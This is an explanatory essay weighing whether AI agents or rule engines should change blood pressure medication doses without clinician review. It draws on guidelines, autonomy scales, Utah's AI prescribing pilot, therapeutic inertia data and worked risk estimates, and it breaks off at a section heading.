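# Should AI agents be allowed to change blood pressure drug doses without clinician review?

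## How blood pressure drugs are adjusted and where software comes in

Hypertension, or high blood pressure, is a long-term condition in which blood presses too hard on the walls of the arteries. It usually causes no symptoms, but over the years it raises the risk of stroke, heart attack, heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Several cheap drugs lower blood pressure well. The right drug and dose differ from person to person, so a clinician usually changes the dose in steps, a process called titration, until the pressure reaches a target or side effects become a problem.

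Software can now collect the readings that a patient takes at home, average them and propose the next dose. People disagree about whether it should also be allowed to change the dose before a doctor, nurse or pharmacist has reviewed the change. Some would let the software act alone, others want a clinician to approve every change, and a third group would let it act within limits that a clinician has authorised beforehand. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that assesses digital health products, about 120 million American adults have hypertension, and one in four of them has it under control.

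### Pressure, targets and drugs

A blood pressure reading has two numbers, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The higher one, the systolic pressure, is the pressure when the heart contracts. The lower one, the diastolic pressure, is the pressure between beats. A reading of 137/79 means 137 systolic and 79 diastolic.

In the United States, the goal for nearly all adults is below 130/80, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 national guideline. The exceptions are people in institutional care, people with a short life expectancy and pregnant women. In Europe, the systolic target for most people on treatment is 120 to 129, according to the European Society of Cardiology's account of its new guideline (ESC, 2024). Patients who cannot tolerate that should get their pressure as low as they reasonably can. A pressure of 135/85 is classed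 as stage 1 hypertension in the US but as "elevated" in Europe.

Experts agree less about how far to lower blood pressure. According to a European Renal Association commentary, the US guideline encourages a systolic pressure below 120, whereas the European Society of Hypertension advised in 2023 against actively aiming that low. A clinician can settle this disagreement patient by patient, but software needs specific upper and lower limits for each patient, and someone has to choose them.

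Most treatment draws on four classes of drug.

| Class | Example | How it lowers pressure | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors | lisinopril, ramipril | Less of the hormone angiotensin II, which tightens arteries | Potassium, kidney function, dry cough |
| Angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) | losartan | Block the same hormone where it acts | Potassium, kidney function |
| Calcium channel blockers | amlodipine | Relax the muscle in artery walls | Ankle swelling |
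| Thiazide-type diuretics | chlorthalidone | Make the kidneys pass more salt and water | Low sodium, low potassium |

Blood pressure readings alone are not enough to guide treatment with ACE inhibitors, because a patient's home readings can look excellent while potassium rises in the blood. These drugs reduce angiotensin II, which prompts the adrenal glands to release aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. With less aldosterone, potassium builds up, and a high level can disturb the heart's rhythm, often without warning symptoms. Angiotensin II also maintains the pressure inside the kidneys' filters. When an ACE inhibitor lowers that pressure, the kidneys filter less, and creatinine, a waste product they normally clear, rises in the blood. Clinicians expect a small rise, but a large one can point to dehydration or narrowed kidney arteries, and they then have to lower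 the dose or stop the drug. They therefore test potassium and creatinine before treatment and again one to four weeks after starting the drug or increasing the dose.

### The home average

One reading is weak evidence of a patient's usual blood pressure, because pressure shifts with stress, posture, caffeine and the time of day. Dose decisions therefore rest on a home average, the mean of several days of readings. *Home blood pressure monitoring* (Parati, Stergiou and colleagues, 2021), a position paper for the European Society of Hypertension, recommends measuring for three to seven days, with two readings each morning and two each evening. *Home Blood Pressure Monitoring* (2021) gives US family doctors nearly the same advice: a full week, with at least a minute between paired readings, feet flat on the floor, the cuff at heart level and no talking. The American Heart Association warns against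 relying on smartwatches and other cuffless devices until they become more precise.

Here is an invented patient on the shortest permitted schedule.

| Day | Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Day's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148/84 | 144/82 | 142/80 | 142/82 | 144/82 |
| 2 | 138/80 | 134/78 | 134/76 | 130/74 | 134/77 |
| 3 | 137/79 | 133/77 | 132/76 | 130/76 | 133/77 |

The twelve systolic readings add up to 1,644 and average 137. The diastolic readings add up to 944 and average 79 after rounding, so the home average is 137/79.

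First-day readings often run high, and the European group used to tell doctors to discard them. Parati and colleagues no longer insist on discarding them because the first day makes little difference over a longer schedule, but they grant that it can matter over three days, as it does here. Without day 1, the same patient averages 133.5/77. They suggest a home systolic pressure of 125 to 135 for most people on treatment. Software with an upper limit of 135 would propose a higher dose if it used the full average, but no change if it left out day 1. With the American goal of 130 as its limit, it would propose an increase in both cases. Even when the readings are accurate, the patient's treatment depends on an averaging rule and a limit that a person chose before the first measurement.

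### One cycle of titration

Suppose this patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day and her clinician has set a home blood pressure target below 130/80. Her average of 137/79 is above that target.

Before changing the dose, the clinician asks whether the patient takes her tablets. Parati and colleagues point out that poor adherence is the most common reason treatment seems not to work. If she skips half her tablets, doubling the dose doesn't address the cause, and her pressure may fall too far if she later takes them all. The clinician also asks about side effects, such as cough or dizziness on standing, and about new medicines. Ibuprofen, for example, raises blood pressure and strains the kidneys when taken with an ACE inhibitor. Her latest potassium and creatinine results must also be acceptable.

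If all this is in order, the clinician might raise lisinopril to 20 mg or add a low dose of a drug from a second class, which often lowers pressure more than doubling the first drug's dose. The blood test follows within weeks, and it takes about a month for a new set of home readings to show the full effect. If the average is still above target, the clinician repeats the cycle one step higher. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* (Skalidis, Maurizi and colleagues, 2025) describes the European order of steps: two drugs together for most patients at the outset, then three, then a separate pathway for hypertension that resists treatment.

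Adjusting blood pressure drugs is straightforward but slow. A patient who needs three steps and sees a clinician every three months waits most of a year to reach the target pressure. Clinicians also sometimes fail to change treatment when the pressure is above target, a problem called therapeutic inertia.

Software can enter at every point in the cycle:

- **Measuring.** A connected cuff sends readings to an app, which checks that there are enough of them and works out the average.
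- **Comparing.** The program tests the average against the patient's target. A condition that makes it propose a new dose, such as an average above target, is a dose-change trigger.
- **Checking.** The program asks about missed tablets and dizziness, and looks up kidney results and other medicines in the health record.
- **Changing the dose.** The program can leave the proposal in a queue for a clinician, as a pending trigger, or send the new dose straight to the patient.
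- **Waiting.** It can order the blood test, send reminders and hold back the next step until the result arrives.

At any of these points the program can also hand the case to a clinician, which is called escalation. Some systems specialise in triage, which ranks patients by urgency without changing their doses. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent reliably triaged remotely monitored patients. The disagreement is almost entirely about the fourth item on the list, although a mistake in any of the first three will carry through to it.

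### Rule engines and AI agents

Two kinds of software can do this work. One is a rule engine, which applies explicit written rules and gives the same output for the same input. For example, a rule might propose 20 mg if the average of at least twelve readings is 135 systolic or more, the last potassium result is normal and the patient reports no dizziness. A pharmacist can read that rule, object to it and test it on a thousand past cases before it is used on any patient. Skalidis and colleagues propose similar titration software that would follow the guideline's steps, check for drug interactions and other illnesses, and leave exceptions to clinicians.

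An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, writes that such agents go beyond older decision support by planning towards a goal, using other software as tools and adapting their next action to what they have just found. Dinc, in a 2026 viewpoint, adds reflection and memory to the list. If a patient writes, "I stopped the white one because of the cough," a rule engine can use that information only if somebody built a field for it. An agent can work out that the white one is probably lisinopril, ask when she stopped and see from the record that an ARB would be the usual replacement.

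That flexibility also means that an agent's output can change with the wording of a message, and nobody can predict its behaviour from a written set of rules. According to Ardic, most of the evidence on clinical agents comes from technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, with little prospective testing in routine practice.

Developers can combine a language model, which talks to the patient and gathers the facts, with a rule engine, which picks the dose. The dosing rules can still be inspected, but a sound rule can produce the wrong dose if the model records the facts incorrectly. For example, the model might record "no dizziness" for a patient who said she felt "a bit swimmy" in the mornings. Trials of fixed rules are therefore relevant to an agent only if fixed rules still choose the dose, and even then they do not test how accurately the model gathers facts.

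Some systems fit neither description. CURATE.AI uses a handful of a patient's own measurements to plot how they respond to different doses, and recommends doses from that curve. Skalidis and colleagues, who searched the literature to the end of 2024, found no other AI system for adjusting blood pressure drugs that had reached a published randomised trial. For CURATE.AI, they found a trial protocol but no full results.

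### What "without clinician review" means

From here on, clinician review means that a doctor, nurse or pharmacist examines one proposed change for one patient before it takes effect. Reading a monthly summary of changes already made is useful supervision, but it does not count as review.

In February 2026, PHTI published a four-level scale that suits the question well because its examples are about prescribing for blood pressure. It grew out of a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, distinguishes five levels, A0 to A4, for clinical software of any kind. The two scales match roughly as follows.

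| PHTI level | PHTI's blood pressure example | Nearest level in Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | The device shows trends, and the clinician decides on any change | A0, informational support |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI recommends a change, and a clinician must approve it | A1, advisory support, or A2, human-confirmed execution |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if readings cross a safety threshold | A3, bounded delegated action |
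| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight | A4, adaptive autonomous management |

Clinicians approve each dose change at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Liu and Liu draw the same line between A2 and A3 and call it the delegation boundary. Requiring a clinician to approve every change would limit software to Level 2, while "without clinician review" covers Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, software changes doses within limits authorised in advance, and clinicians still approve the algorithm and handle exceptions. At Level 4, software acts alone, and clinicians neither approve the algorithm nor handle exceptions.

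The five-level scale is more exact about what approval requires. At A2, a clinician's authorisation must be explicit, informed, specific to the case and given before the action. A system that sends each new dose to the patient after 24 hours unless a clinician objects would go beyond A2, even though its makers might describe it as supervised, because silence is not explicit authorisation. Liu and Liu also classify each action in its setting rather than the product as a whole, so one program could be at A3 for raising lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg and at A2 for adding a second drug.

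PHTI holds that AI must progress to Levels 3 and 4 to deliver its full value in hypertension, while Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate for some tasks.

### What products do today

PHTI places most products on sale at Level 1 or 2. It calls Level 3 "limited in practice" and Level 4 hypothetical, since no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operates without oversight. The evidence it cites for Level 3 comes from pilots of autonomous coaching, and the underlying study tested lifestyle advice. According to Skalidis and colleagues, systolic pressure in that study fell by 5.6 mm Hg over 12 weeks among 141 adults, and fewer than 6 percent of them needed a clinician to step in. The study had no control group and the software did not adjust anyone's drugs, so the evidence for Level 3 is weaker than it may look.

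Nothing announced since February appears to have changed this for blood pressure drugs. The most direct attempt is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H to develop an AI agent for heart disease that would, among other things, adjust medication. No such agent exists yet with FDA authorisation, according to the text of Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026), despite its headline, and authorisation is expected to take about three years. FDA authorisation may also become a less complete guide to what patients are using. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a new federal pilot that lets generative AI devices reach patients before they have been proven safe.

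Utah has gone further than most states in letting software prescribe. In January 2026 it approved a pilot in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions with no human involved. The pilot covers 190 common medicines but excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables. In October the state added three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. Titration differs from renewal because it involves choosing a new dose rather than repeating one a clinician chose.

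The closest thing to an authorised precedent is in diabetes. In September 2026 the FDA cleared MODI, an app from DreaMed Diabetes that gives insulin dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject it (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). US regulators will evidently let software send a new dose straight to a patient in at least one disease, even with a drug that can do serious harm within hours. A mistaken change in lisinopril dose is usually less dangerous on the day than a mistaken insulin dose. But MODI uses a continuous glucose monitor, which picks up a bad dose within hours, whereas a blood pressure cuff takes weeks to show the effect of a new lisinopril dose and does not measure potassium.

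## The case for letting software act alone

Some people who run home blood pressure programmes expect clinicians to stop approving dose changes within a few years. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has built an AI assistant for its programme, but a human still makes the dose changes. Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation there, predicted in February 2026 that in five years "we're not going to have a human doing those titrations", according to MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*. Paul Testa, the group's chief health informatics officer, agreed that "there's no reason to".

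Testa argues that a program can carry out the steps because they follow well-established guidelines and rely on objective home readings. He says patients now take six to nine months to reach their target because every small adjustment needs another contact with the clinic. He thinks clinicians know what to do, but the health system is slow to let them do it. MedCity News gives no data to support the six-to-nine-month figure.

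Both men want clinicians to spend more time on patient education, shared decisions and unusual cases, where AI still struggles. Their plan needs a clinician to take the unusual cases the software hands over, so it is closer to Level 3 on the PHTI scale than to Level 4, even though they talk of removing the human from titration.

### How many patients are above target

The case starts from how poorly the present system performs. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024) counts people as having hypertension if their pressure is at least 130/80 or they have a prescription to lower it. Of the US adults in this group from August 2021 to August 2023, 59.2 percent knew they had hypertension, 51.2 percent took medication for it and 20.7 percent had a pressure below 130/80. Control is similarly low worldwide.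 WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025) reports that 1.4 billion people have hypertension and just over one in five have it under control.

Titration software can only adjust a dose that someone already takes, so adults on medication are the more relevant group. Hardy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Trends in Blood Pressure Control among US Adults With Hypertension* that 39.9 percent of them were below 130/80 in the same two years, and 68.3 percent were below 140/90. About 60 percent of treated adults would therefore meet the trigger for a dose change at today's American goal, but only about 32 percent would at the older one. The survey measured each person on a single visit, so using home averages would move some people above the goal and others below it.

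Shakia Hardy, the lead author, returned to the survey in February 2026. She found that 79.1 percent of adults with hypertension were above the 130/80 goal, and that 61.3 percent of that group took no medication, according to HCPLive's *Most US Adults With Uncontrolled Blood Pressure Not Taking Medication*. That leaves about 31 percent of all adults with hypertension, roughly 37 million people, who take drugs and are still above goal. These are the people titration software could help immediately. More than half of them were at least 10 mm Hg above goal, and a quarter were at least 20 above.

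### Therapeutic inertia

Many of these patients do see a doctor, who measures a high pressure but leaves the treatment unchanged. *Trends in Blood Pressure Treatment Intensification in Older Adults With Hypertension* (Chiu et al., 2023) examined US clinic visits between 2008 and 2018 by people aged 60 or over. Doctors added a drug at 11.1 percent of visits where pressure was above the American cardiologists' target, and at 18.9 percent of visits where it was above a looser target from two societies of general physicians. These figures somewhat understate how often doctors intensified treatment, because they don't count dose increases for existing drugs.

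*Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management* (Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues, 2026), a Spanish study, gives a fairer picture because it counted any change of drug or dose over 90 days. It found no change for 208 of 422 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure (49.3 percent), after excluding patients who persistently failed to take their tablets.

Rates elsewhere vary widely. Cardiologists in Burkina Faso did not change treatment at 86 percent of the visits that called for it, according to *Modelling factors associated with therapeutic inertia in hypertensive patients*. In *Antihypertensive treatment in a general uncontrolled hypertensive population in Belgium and Luxembourg*, family doctors left treatment unchanged for only 16 percent of patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Those doctors knew what the study was about, and the researchers think this made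 them readier to act than usual.

*Many older adults may not get the intensive blood pressure treatment* (Christensen, 2022) reports that Kenneth Mukamal, the senior author of the US study of older adults, suggested automatic alerts in the medical record. But a small trial in Sri Lanka and Nigeria suggests that giving doctors better data and a clear rule may not be enough to get them to step up treatment. *Long-Term Efficacy and Safety of a Novel Low-Dose Triple Single-Pill Combination* (Salam, de Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 patients whose home cuffs sent readings automatically to the trial database. The medication was free, and the protocol told doctors to step up treatment whenever the home average was 130/80 or higher, unless they had a compelling reason not to. At week 6, 23 patients were above that limit, and the doctors left 16 of them on the same dose.

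This is the best evidence for letting software change doses without approval. If the software only proposes a dose, the same doctors can ignore it. The gain could be large. Hardy and colleagues cite a simulation in which the share of US adults with controlled pressure rose above 80 percent when doctors intensified treatment at 62 percent of visits with uncontrolled pressure instead of 13 percent. A result like this depends on patients accepting and taking the extra drugs.

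### Too few clinicians

Mann also argues that the staff needed to deliver the care in the guidelines do not exist, and that AI would fill "a missing workforce". He gives the example of dietitians, saying no health system will ever hire 50,000 of them. The example fits lifestyle counselling better than adjusting doses, because counselling takes hours per patient while approving one dose change may take minutes.

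Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages the ADVOCATE programme, makes a similar point about heart disease. He says the barrier is too often "access to a clinician who can guide the care". According to ARPA-H, nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. But ADVOCATE's patient-facing agents are for heart failure, and family doctors and nurses treat most uncomplicated hypertension. The programme also pays for a second AI system to supervise the first, which is one way to check the software without clinicians.

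Primary care is short of time as well as people. Mukamal told Christensen that doctors struggle to treat blood pressure aggressively in a 15-minute visit that also has to cover cholesterol, diet, weight and paperwork. In the same article, Robert Brook, a cardiovascular specialist at Wayne State University, said growing evidence supports "reducing or eliminating the mandatory role for physicians" in managing uncomplicated hypertension day to day. He was speaking of pharmacists, nurses and trained community health workers who follow an algorithm. His view supports taking doctors out of routine dose changes, but most of their replacements could still review each change.

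The clinician shortage does not explain most uncontrolled hypertension in the US. More than 80 percent of adults with blood pressure above goal had health insurance and a usual place of care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Data* (2026). Hardy told HCPLive that she blames the way care systems manage patients more than lack of access. This weakens the workforce argument for letting software act alone and strengthens the argument based on clinical inertia.

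### What a three-week wait costs

Suppose a patient's home systolic pressure averages 144 mm Hg, and reaching 129 takes three dose steps, each lowering it by 5 mm Hg. Each cycle takes four weeks. We can compare software that changes the dose at once with software whose proposals each wait three weeks for clinician review. The three-week wait is an assumption, and real waits could range from an hour to several months.

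| Event | No wait | Three-week wait at each step |
|---|---|---|
| First dose change | Week 0 | Week 3 |
| Second dose change | Week 4 | Week 10 |
| Third dose change | Week 8 | Week 17 |
| Home average confirms the target | Week 12 | Week 21 |

Waiting for clinician approval delays the patient's three 5 mm Hg reductions by three, six and nine weeks. Her total excess is 5 × (3 + 6 + 9) = 90 mm Hg-weeks, the same as having blood pressure 5 mm Hg too high for 18 weeks.

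To turn this into risk, one needs an estimate of what 5 mm Hg is worth. The Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pooled data from 48 randomised trials in 2021, found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cuts the risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a stroke or heart attack, by about 10 percent. If this patient's risk is 1 percent a year, the extra risk from waiting is:

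0.01 × 0.10 × 18/52 ≈ 0.00035

That is about one extra event for every 2,900 patients like her. This is probably an overestimate, because the trials ran for years and the benefit may take time to build up. No individual patient would notice a difference this small, but among a million such patients it would mean about 350 extra strokes, heart attacks and similar events, which a health system should care about.

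Testa's upper figure of nine months would mean a wait of about nine weeks at each step, tripling the extra risk to roughly one in 1,000. If nobody changes her dose for a year, she accumulates 720 mm Hg-weeks more than on the schedule with no wait, which is eight times the excess from three-week waits. The case for autonomy therefore depends much more on dose changes that nobody makes than on changes that are delayed by review. A clinic that answered every proposal within two days would remove nearly all the extra risk from waiting, provided its clinicians did not reject or ignore sound proposals.

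### Justified caution and other causes of delay

Some of what researchers count as inertia is good judgement. Abellán Alemán and colleagues did not record why doctors left treatment unchanged, but they list several sound reasons for doing so. The patient may have started a new drug recently, may want to try diet and exercise first, or may already take so many drugs that another would do little good. Mukamal adds that doctors worry about older patients falling.

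The Spanish results give some support to the cautious doctors. After 90 days, 47.1 percent of the patients with unchanged treatment were still above target, compared with 43.7 percent of those whose treatment had changed. The study was not randomised and was too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, more than half of the patients whose drugs stayed the same reached their target, perhaps because the first reading was unusually high or because they began taking their tablets more reliably. Software that acted on the first reading would have given them a higher dose they turned out not to need. Averaging home readings would prevent some of these mistakes.

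Supporters can reply that the doctors in the trial by Salam and colleagues had home averages, and that 98 percent of their patients were taking at least four-fifths of their pills at week 6. Neither stray readings nor missed tablets explain much of the inertia there. But 12 of the 23 patients above 130/80 were below 135/85, and the doctors may have thought that close enough. At the end of the year, 88 percent of patients had a clinic pressure below 140/90. If a margin of 5 mm Hg is sensible, supporters would write it into the rule, so that everyone can see it and it applies equally to every patient. That is a fair answer for margins, but a patient's fear of falling is harder to write into a rule.

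Waiting for clinician approval is also only one cause of delay, and for most people it is not the main one. *Examining the Hypertension Control Cascade in Adults With Uncontrolled Hypertension* reports that 57.8 million of the 100.4 million US adults with uncontrolled hypertension in 2017 to 2020 did not know they had it. Rural patients face longer journeys and have fewer pharmacies nearby, according to a summary of an American Heart Association statement by epocrates, a medical reference service. Some patients simply don't want more treatment. Hardy has heard from clinicians that patients know the old 140/90 limit and hesitate to go lower. Removing approval helps none of these people directly. Supporters answer that autonomous software could also start treatment, and participants in the PHTI workshop named newly diagnosed patients as one of two groups to serve first. Someone would still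 have to take a first reading, and the patient would have to be willing to take the drugs.

Missed tablets are the most awkward problem for a system that raises doses when readings are high. At the start of the Spanish study, 140 patients (17.8 percent) were not taking their drugs as prescribed. After standard encouragement, 114 of them started to. In Burkina Faso, the odds of a doctor leaving treatment unchanged were about 15 times as high when the patient was not taking it properly, which looks more like good judgment than neglect. Software can ask about missed tablets before every dose change, and more often than a clinic can. Like a doctor, it depends on honest answers, and a clinician who reviews the proposed change can read the same answers.

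### Which care to compare it with

The broadest reply to these objections is that current care has the same faults. Participants in a workshop held by PHTI felt strongly that autonomous software should have to match the care patients actually receive in their area. They rejected ideal care as the standard because only about half of patients get what the guidelines recommend. That figure is from a 2003 study, but recent control rates also show that care falls short. Participants compared this to self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect even though cars that were merely safer than human drivers would already save lives. The workshop included technology developers and investors, who gain from a lower standard, but the principle is sound. A patient whose blood pressure has been 155 for three years gains nothing from a standard that denies her good software when she isn't getting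 good care from doctors either.

Workshop participants agreed less about how much evidence to require. Some thought it would be impossible to run a randomised trial of every new version of a model, and suggested that poorly funded clinics might accept weaker evidence when their patients' alternatives are clearly worse. Some people outside the workshop still call for randomised trials throughout.

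Comparing autonomous software only with present care also leaves out an important alternative, the same software with a clinician approving each change. If autonomous software brought 60 percent of patients to their target blood pressure in a clinic that now manages 40 percent, that would be a good reason to use the software. It would be a reason to drop approval only if the version with approval did clearly worse or cost too much to run. Trials of rule-based titration help compare the software with present care, and the measured benefit of clinician review helps compare the versions with and without approval.

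The case for letting software act alone is strongest for patients with no clinic that will reply, because their alternative may be no titration at all. For patients whose clinic replies within a day, it saves a few days over the whole course of titration. But patients with poor access can also be sicker and riskier to treat without supervision, and the workshop's participants could not agree whether autonomous software should start with high-risk or low-risk patients.

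## The case for a clinician approving every change

The fullest public argument for clinician approval has come in response to Utah's pilot of automatic prescription renewals, a smaller task than adjusting doses. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Doctronic's system can renew drugs for hypertension, among other conditions. Most of the objections to automatic renewal apply more strongly to software that picks a new dose.

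### The dispute in Utah

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a panel of clinicians that advises the state's licensing division, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight physicians and three physician assistants. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They wrote that each refill needs a fresh assessment "to safely adjust doses", look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without one, a patient may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

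That last complaint could also support the case against requiring clinician approval. When a patient keeps renewing a dose that is too low, the problem is therapeutic inertia, which titration software is meant to fix.

The state refused the next day. Two officials explained the pilot's three phases in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in Phase Three, physicians check a random sample. In all three phases, the software must ask about side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and pass complex cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

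Utah officials' main reason for not suspending the pilot was that it was still in Phase One. This answers the Board only during Phase One, because in the later phases most patients would receive their drugs before any clinician had reviewed the renewal. The officials have defended unreviewed renewals, but not unreviewed dose changes. The state forbids the software to modify treatment plans, so it could not raise lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg in any phase.

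*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes several doctors on the pilot. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, said that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

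Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license AI medical services, says the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial stake, and so does Doctronic, but we can't judge whether the doctors are right from either stake. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical jobs to protect, also supports the Board.

### What the medical associations want

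In June 2026, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates told the association's leaders to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in healthcare, including AI that prescribes. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such tools would have to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* adds the principle that AI should assist rather than decide autonomously.

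The phrase "at the direction of" is open to interpretation, since a doctor who had approved a standing protocol for a patient could fairly claim that the software was acting at her direction. The delegates also ordered a study of how AI that performs clinical functions might be regulated and licensed, so they have not settled the question.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, came closer to demanding approval each time. In a June letter to the Board, it objected to any system that approves renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". It would drop its opposition if independent evidence showed that autonomous renewal was safe, effective and fair, with appropriate physician oversight still in place. The College does not accept high agreement between the AI and its reviewers as sufficient evidence.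 It also wants to know whether the system misses clinically significant problems, since the AI and its reviewers can agree when both have overlooked the same one.

Public Citizen takes the firmest position. It lists modifying a prescription among the acts that should remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances", and it sets no date or level of evidence at which that would change. The doctors' organisations mostly want to keep clinician approval until someone proves it unnecessary, whereas supporters of autonomy want proof that approval helps.

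### Why changing a dose is a larger act than renewing one

A renewal repeats a dose the patient has already taken, often for years. If 10 mg of lisinopril were going to raise her potassium dangerously, an earlier blood test would probably have shown it. But she hasn't taken 20 mg before. Before her dose is raised, someone has to decide whether her blood pressure really is too high, whether a higher dose is the right response, how large the increase should be and when to test her blood.

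Wrongly refusing a renewal can also do more harm than wrongly holding back a dose increase. If software refuses a renewal, the patient may run out of tablets and her blood pressure will climb, whereas if it holds back an increase, she stays on her current dose. By the estimate in the previous section, even a three-week wait at each of three steps causes about one extra cardiovascular event per 2,900 patients. Waiting for a clinician to check a proposed increase therefore adds fairly little risk.

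Waiting for approval can harm a patient when the software recommends lowering a dose. A patient who feels faint and has a systolic pressure of 95 should not wait three weeks for a clinician to approve the change. A rule that clinicians approve every change therefore needs either very fast review or an exception for stopping and reducing drugs.

Titration also involves repeated dose changes, so a single faulty cuff can lead to several wrong increases. Suppose a patient's cuff reads 10 mm Hg too high. A program that only renews prescriptions would keep her dose the same and do no new harm. A titration program would keep raising the dose until the cuff showed 129, when her true pressure would be 119. A clinician could catch this by measuring her pressure with another cuff, but not by approving each step from the same home readings.

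### What the readings leave out

The patient described earlier, who takes 10 mg of lisinopril and averages 137/79 at home, may have missed tablets during a stomach bug, started a decongestant or slept badly because of pain, any of which could have raised her average. She may also have fallen on the stairs last week and told only her daughter. If she is pregnant, any dose is wrong, because ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril can harm the fetus. The twelve cuff readings don't show any of this, and her medical record may not either. A nurse who has known her for years might find out in a two-minute phone call.

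This is probably the argument doctors find most convincing, and it fits Smith's experience, but Smith was talking about patients he sees. A clinician who works through a list of pending triggers between appointments has the same readings and record as the software. Unless she contacts the patient, she will also approve the increase for the pregnant woman. The argument therefore supports keeping patients in contact with someone who knows them more than it supports requiring a clinician to approve every change.

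Software can ask about missed tablets, falls, new medicines and pregnancy before every change. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) argues that a reliable system should refer a patient to a professional if her kidney function has worsened, she has started another drug or she reports an unexpected symptom.

An AI agent can still miss facts that nobody thought to ask about. Patients don't always know which facts matter, and even an agent that asks follow-up questions may stop too early. In the Utah pilot, reviewing physicians wanted more information before renewing 9 percent of the prescriptions the AI had recommended for renewal, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

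### One faulty rule and many patients

Clinicians make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one on the same day. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each adjust doses for 200 patients, and each has a 1 percent chance of some bad habit, such as raising ACE inhibitors without looking at the last potassium result. Now suppose a single program looks after all 200,000 patients and has a 1 percent chance of the same fault. The expected number of patients exposed is identical:

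Clinicians: 1,000 × 0.01 × 200 = 2,000

One program: 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000

If the clinicians' habits are independent, the number exposed will usually fall between 800 and 3,200. With the program, it will be zero 99 times out of 100 and 200,000 the other time. A health system has good reason to fear the program's pattern more, because it can handle a small, steady amount of harm more easily than a large amount all at once.

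If clinics share the same AI agent, a fault in it can also harm the same kind of patient at all of them. The American College of Physicians warns that AI tools can give unsafe results for atypical patients, and wants the tools tested for whether they serve some groups worse than others. If an agent's dosing rule works well for people with healthy kidneys but badly for people with kidney disease, patients with kidney disease can't avoid the rule by changing clinics.

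Clinician approval guards against this only if clinicians judge each change for themselves. The College worries about automation bias, and Public Citizen about "rubber-stamp approval" under pressure to work fast. If all 1,000 clinicians click "approve" without looking, their approvals add nothing. But if just 50 of them noticed the missing potassium check and reported it, the developer could correct the rule for everyone.

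Supporters of autonomy reply that a developer can correct a shared software rule once, whereas ten clinicians with the same bad habit have to be found and retrained one by one. Perrone reports a small example from Utah, where several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the renewal list after people raised safety concerns. A developer can also try each new rule on 1,000 patients and wait for their blood tests before applying it to the rest, which greatly reduces the worst-case harm.

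This is a good reply for a rule engine, whose mistakes are repeatable and therefore easier to trace, but a weaker one for a language model that misinterprets a symptom only when the patient words it in a certain way. With either system, a dosing fault could go unnoticed for months if nobody compares the lab results of patients whose doses the software has raised, because high potassium often causes no symptoms.

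### Someone to answer for the decision

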